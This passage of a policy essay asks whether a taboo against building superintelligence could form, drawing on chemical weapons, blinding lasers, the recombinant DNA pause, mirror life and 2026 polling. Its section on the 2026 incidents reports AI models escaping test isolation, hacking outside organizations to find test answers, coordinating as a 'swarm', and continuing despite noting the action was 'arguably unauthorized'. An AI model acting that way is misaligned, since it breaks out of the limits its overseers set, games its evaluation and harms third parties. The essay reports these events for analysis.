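In Hurd's terms, a company that keeps recalculating its commitments as its rivals' conduct changes is acting out of self-interest. Yet most of the powers that joined the Geneva Protocol also made their commitments depend on how other states behaved, and the norm against gas grew stronger anyway. The greater weakness of a safety framework is that the company that wrote it can usually rewrite it. If companies tightened their frameworks just as competition became fiercer, that would suggest they had begun to internalize them.

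### When companies might support a ban

Chemical makers came to support a ban after their interests changed in several ways. AI companies are in a similar position in some of these respects but not others.

| Chemical makers by the 1990s | AI companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No longer made the forbidden product | Some are trying to build superintelligence |
| Could go on selling everything else | Could do so under a narrow ban, but a low limit on computing would stop much of their current work |
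| Had suffered from public anger | Face growing public anger, so far mostly over data centers and jobs |
| Helped write the inspection rules | Already draft and lobby for legislation |
| Would lose trade if their country stayed out | Face no such penalty |

The first difference is the most important, because AI companies would have to abandon a goal that some of them describe as their main purpose. They are more likely to abandon it if governments act first, for example by refusing to buy the systems or by making investors doubt that anyone will be allowed to sell them.

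Countries that joined a ban could copy the trade penalty by refusing to sell advanced chips to companies in countries that had not. This might work if the United States and the few countries that supply the chip industry all took part. Without the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is, the other members would have little to withhold.

A ban would also have to bind competitors. Webber argued that the chemical treaty simply made other countries do what the United States was already doing. An AI company that has accepted costly safeguards could similarly gain from a law imposing them on everyone. The largest companies might even welcome complicated rules. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary who opposed the chemical treaty, warned that big firms can cope with regulations that keep smaller ones out of the market.

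The leading developers would still have a reason to resist a limit on model capabilities, because their rivals are only months behind. Everyone would soon be selling roughly the same product, and prices would fall. But the leaders would no longer have to keep spending to build more capable models than their rivals. The building boom has pushed even Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in, and the research firm Gartner has warned that much of the spending may never pay off. If investors came to agree, a ban that stopped everyone at once could be a relief.

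Bad publicity could also divide the industry. Most large technology companies earn money from products unrelated to superintelligence, and they might disown a reckless developer to protect those products, as chemical makers distanced themselves from chemical weapons. But if people were angry at AI in general, companies would gain little by giving up superintelligence alone.

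## Whether revulsion needs a disaster first

Disasters don't reliably produce revulsion, though many people argue that AI can have no taboo because it has had no Hiroshima. Most Americans approved of the atomic bombings in 1945, and it took about a decade for a majority to oppose using the bomb first. Disasters can also speed up an arms race. The gas attack at Ypres in 1915 led the Allies to make gas of their own, and the bombing of Hiroshima led Stalin to hurry the Soviet bomb project.

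It is harder to tell whether revulsion can develop without a disaster. Governments and scientists have sometimes held back from a technology before it had seriously hurt anyone, and their reasons matter as much as the timing.

### Lasers that blind

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). The idea made little progress for two decades. When Sweden and Switzerland raised it at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, which led the campaign for a ban. Opponents argued that it was better to be blinded than killed, and many officials saw no reason to limit how armies injured enemy soldiers in combat.

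The Red Cross had no victims of laser weapons to show, so it put soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War on the cover of its 1994 brochure, in which it asked whether lasers would be the gas of the 1990s. Price would call this grafting. Because the campaign relied on people's memory of a disaster, the case is weaker evidence that revulsion can develop without one.

Governments became more interested when they learned that blinding lasers were real. In the spring of 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometer away. Human Rights Watch publicized ten American laser programs, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary. The United States had been the only country to oppose a ban outright at talks that January,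 but on September 1 the Pentagon changed its position. Six weeks later, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a ban by consensus.

Governments gave up very little by banning blinding lasers. The United States canceled its rifle-mounted laser, a program that Arkin says would have cost about $250 million, but a Pentagon official said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding people. Armies kept the lasers they used to measure distances and guide weapons, and could still dazzle enemies temporarily. The ban prohibits using or transferring blinding lasers, but not making them, and it has no inspections.

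So far the restraint has lasted. Norinco seems to have withdrawn its laser from sale, and the United Nations treaty record *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* lists 109 parties. In 2022 CNAS judged that the ban had worked remarkably well. The 1899 pledge against gas shells also came before the weapon, but it failed as soon as armies wanted to use gas, and no army seems to have wanted blinding lasers as much as armies wanted gas.

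The Vienna conference was mainly about land mines, which had killed and maimed thousands of people, including civilians in many countries. Governments agreed there to ban a weapon that had hardly hurt anyone, but talks on tighter rules for mines deadlocked because many armies relied on them. Most states accepted a ban on mines two years later, after a campaign that made the victims' injuries widely known. Visible suffering may therefore matter most when people have to give up something they already use.

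### A pause in genetic engineering

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford combined DNA from different organisms, including a virus that can cause tumors. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, worried about what would happen if such DNA got into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Nobody had been hurt, but Berg put off further experiments because he couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe.

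In July 1974 Berg and other prominent biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, as this combined DNA is called. The experiments included giving bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The following February about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and most agreed to resume the work under strict precautions.

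The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976. The most dangerous experiments required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most of this research in the United States and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules.

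The scientists gave up about seven months of work on a promising method. Because everyone stopped, nobody fell behind a rival. Commercial interest was only beginning. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique during the pause, and Genentech, one of the first companies to use it, was founded in 1976.

The pause was meant to be temporary, and the guidelines that replaced it became looser as experiments proved safe. By 2015 they placed few limits on the research, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some of the pause's own supporters soon turned against it. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but voted against the recommendations at Asilomar.

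The biologists acted out of caution, and the research never became shameful. The episode is therefore a good precedent for a pause in AI development, but a poor one for a taboo. They could also learn about the danger in small steps, by studying weakened organisms in sealed rooms. With AI, years of harmless experiments might be misleading if the danger came only from a much more capable system.

### Mirror life

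Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would do the opposite. Nobody has made one, but some scientists once hoped to. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes their enthusiasm for a separate industrial biology that could neither infect ordinary life nor catch its diseases.

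In December 2024, 38 researchers warned that mirror bacteria might get past the immune defenses of people, animals and plants and multiply unchecked, as Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reports. Some of them had been working toward mirror life themselves. At a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers agreed that nobody should create it unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Some of the signatories write in Think Global Health that they know of no scientist who still aims to create it, but that voluntary restraint is not enough. They want governments to make lasting rules.

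Governments have been slower to act. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, but Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

This restraint has required even less sacrifice than the ban on blinding lasers. The European Union, the United States and China had funded projects related to mirror life, some as recently as 2019, BBC Science Focus reports. But Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that mirror bacteria seem to offer no substantial benefits and that scientists are probably at least ten years from being able to make them. Researchers can still make individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs. As with cloning, people agree more readily to rule out the final step than to restrict the research that leads to it. *No one's sure if synthetic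 mirror life will kill us all* reports that Ting Zhu, who works on mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, is among the scientists who call a broad moratorium on early-stage research premature.

The norm against creating mirror life has held for two years, but nobody could have broken it in that time. The condition for lifting the ban may also be impossible to meet. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* reports that experts at a British government meeting in January 2025 noted that people "won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being". Critics of the proposed superintelligence ban make the same objection.

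Mirror life is a closer parallel to superintelligence than blinding lasers are. Nobody has made either one, and both might escape their makers' control and endanger everyone, including the makers. In both fields, scientists who had helped develop the technology were among the first to warn about it. But no large industry depends on mirror life, while investors have put enormous sums into AI.

People can evidently hold back before a disaster, so the claim that restraint in AI must wait for a disaster like Hiroshima is too strong. But only the campaign against blinding lasers relied much on revulsion, and it could draw on the memory of poison gas. The biologists were mostly being careful. None of these groups gave up nearly as much as AI companies would have to under a ban on superintelligence.

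### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be isolated during security tests reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to find answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

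Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems. None of the organizations had noticed, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). The models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access. In two of the incidents, older models carried on even after finding evidence that the systems were real, but the newest model stopped.

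Criminals and other attackers were also using AI. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents, according to CyberScoop. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches from unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, Nippon.com reported, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is at least seven times the earlier daily rate, though AI was probably not involved in all the breaches.

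These incidents differ from gas attacks and fallout in ways that probably make them less revolting.

| | Gas attacks | Fallout from nuclear tests | AI agents' break-ins | AI-assisted cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Soldiers and civilians | Anyone exposed, including children who drank milk | A few organizations, most of them unnamed | Organizations and people whose data they held |
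| Harm | Choking, burns, blindness | Higher risk of cancer | Unauthorized access, some private data taken | Mostly stolen data, lost money and disrupted services |
| Time from act to harm | Minutes to hours | Years | Days, but some victims never noticed | Varies, and victims may not notice for months |
| Who is to blame | The army that released the gas | Governments that tested bombs | Companies that failed to contain their models | The attackers |

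Gas attacks caused bodily harm through a short causal chain, features that Keck and Sikkink associate with successful norms. It is hard to picture any particular victim of the AI incidents, and nobody intended the agents' break-ins. The autumn attacks had human culprits, so people could blame the criminals rather than the technology. The British agency also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, which makes them seem like ordinary crime.

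Fallout is a more encouraging precedent for people who hope AI will acquire a stigma. It was invisible and did its damage slowly, but people grew afraid once scientists found it in milk. An AI-assisted attack could have a similar effect if investigators showed that it had shut down a hospital and killed particular patients.

CNAS also notes that a new way of causing injury can make a weapon seem more horrible. The OpenAI incident was stranger than ordinary hacking. The company found that its agents had left messages for one another, divided up the work and sometimes described themselves as a "swarm". One agent noted that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. This behavior may be the closest AI has come to the insidious quality people saw in poison and radiation.

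### Whether the incidents changed conduct

OpenAI locked away the weights of the model that had done most of the damage and delayed some of its most advanced training runs. It also restricted its models' internet access, increased monitoring and said it would slow the growth of their capabilities when safety required it. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to review their tests. These steps took time and money, and both companies disclosed failures that outsiders might never have traced to them.

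But the companies responded much as an airline would after a near miss. They tried to make their systems safer, and both released more capable models that autumn. The incident did give sponsors of the bill to ban superintelligence an example to cite, but the bill has not become law.

OpenAI also concluded that the world needs security "at the speed of the AI agents", which probably means using more AI for defense. A government could draw the same conclusion from a much worse attack. If people think the only protection against dangerous AI is better AI, a disaster could increase their support for building it.

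### What polls show

Americans were already uneasy about AI before July. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February, 63 percent of those surveyed said AI was advancing "too quickly", 19 percent "at about the right pace" and 2 percent "too slowly". In a YouGov poll on May 9–11 (2026), 71 percent said AI was moving too fast. In October, after the incidents, AP-NORC found that 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly.

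These figures show no sign of a jump, but they come from different questions. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16 percent did. Excluding those people raises the share answering "too quickly" from 63 to 75 percent. Such differences could easily hide a shift of several points after July, but probably not a sudden wave of revulsion.

Opinion of AI had been getting worse for other reasons. In March, 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Jobs and education were prominent worries in that poll. In a YouGov poll from May 29 to June 1, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly.

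Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters polled between May 29 and June 3 said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. In September, 73 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data. Most of the gap is probably due to the questions' wording, since people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely.

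Few surveys cover superintelligence separately from other AI. In one that the Future of Life Institute commissioned in autumn 2025, 64 percent of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should. The institute campaigns for a ban, and many respondents may never have thought about the question. Still, the survey comes closer to measuring a norm than questions about the pace of AI do, because it concerns what developers should be allowed to do.

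Attitudes also vary by region. A 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Ipsos has measured nervousness by asking whether people agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous" (quoted in RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*). Someone who enjoys using a chatbot might still object to superintelligence, so the survey doesn't show that Asian publics would oppose a ban. But campaigners who rely on a general dislike of AI would probably find less of it in Asia.

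### Worry is not yet a norm

A norm needs disapproval as well as fear. People can fear something, such as an earthquake, without thinking that anyone is behaving wrongly.

Most polls on AI measure only fear. In Jain's poll, 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and almost everyone who expected it to cause extinction did not name it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more even as their opinion of it fell. People can use a chatbot and oppose superintelligence without contradiction, but growing use is evidence against a stigma on AI as a whole.

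Pollsters in the 1950s asked about a particular act, using nuclear weapons first. In a comparable survey today, they would ask whether a company that tried to build superintelligence was doing something wrong, and whether respondents would work for it or buy its products. Voters have already acted on their dislike of AI by rejecting data centers, but people can oppose a data center because of its size or the electricity it uses, without having any view about superintelligence.

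A disaster would probably most strengthen norms whose violations are easy to picture. If an autonomous drone attacked a school bus after mistaking it for a military vehicle, people would see the victims and understand what the machine had done. They might come to abhor machines that choose human targets, as they came to abhor gas, but they would learn little about superintelligence from the attack.

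An accident with a system close to superintelligence would be more relevant, but it would have to be serious enough to convince people and limited enough for them to recover. Even then, they might blame one careless company and trust its rivals to do better.
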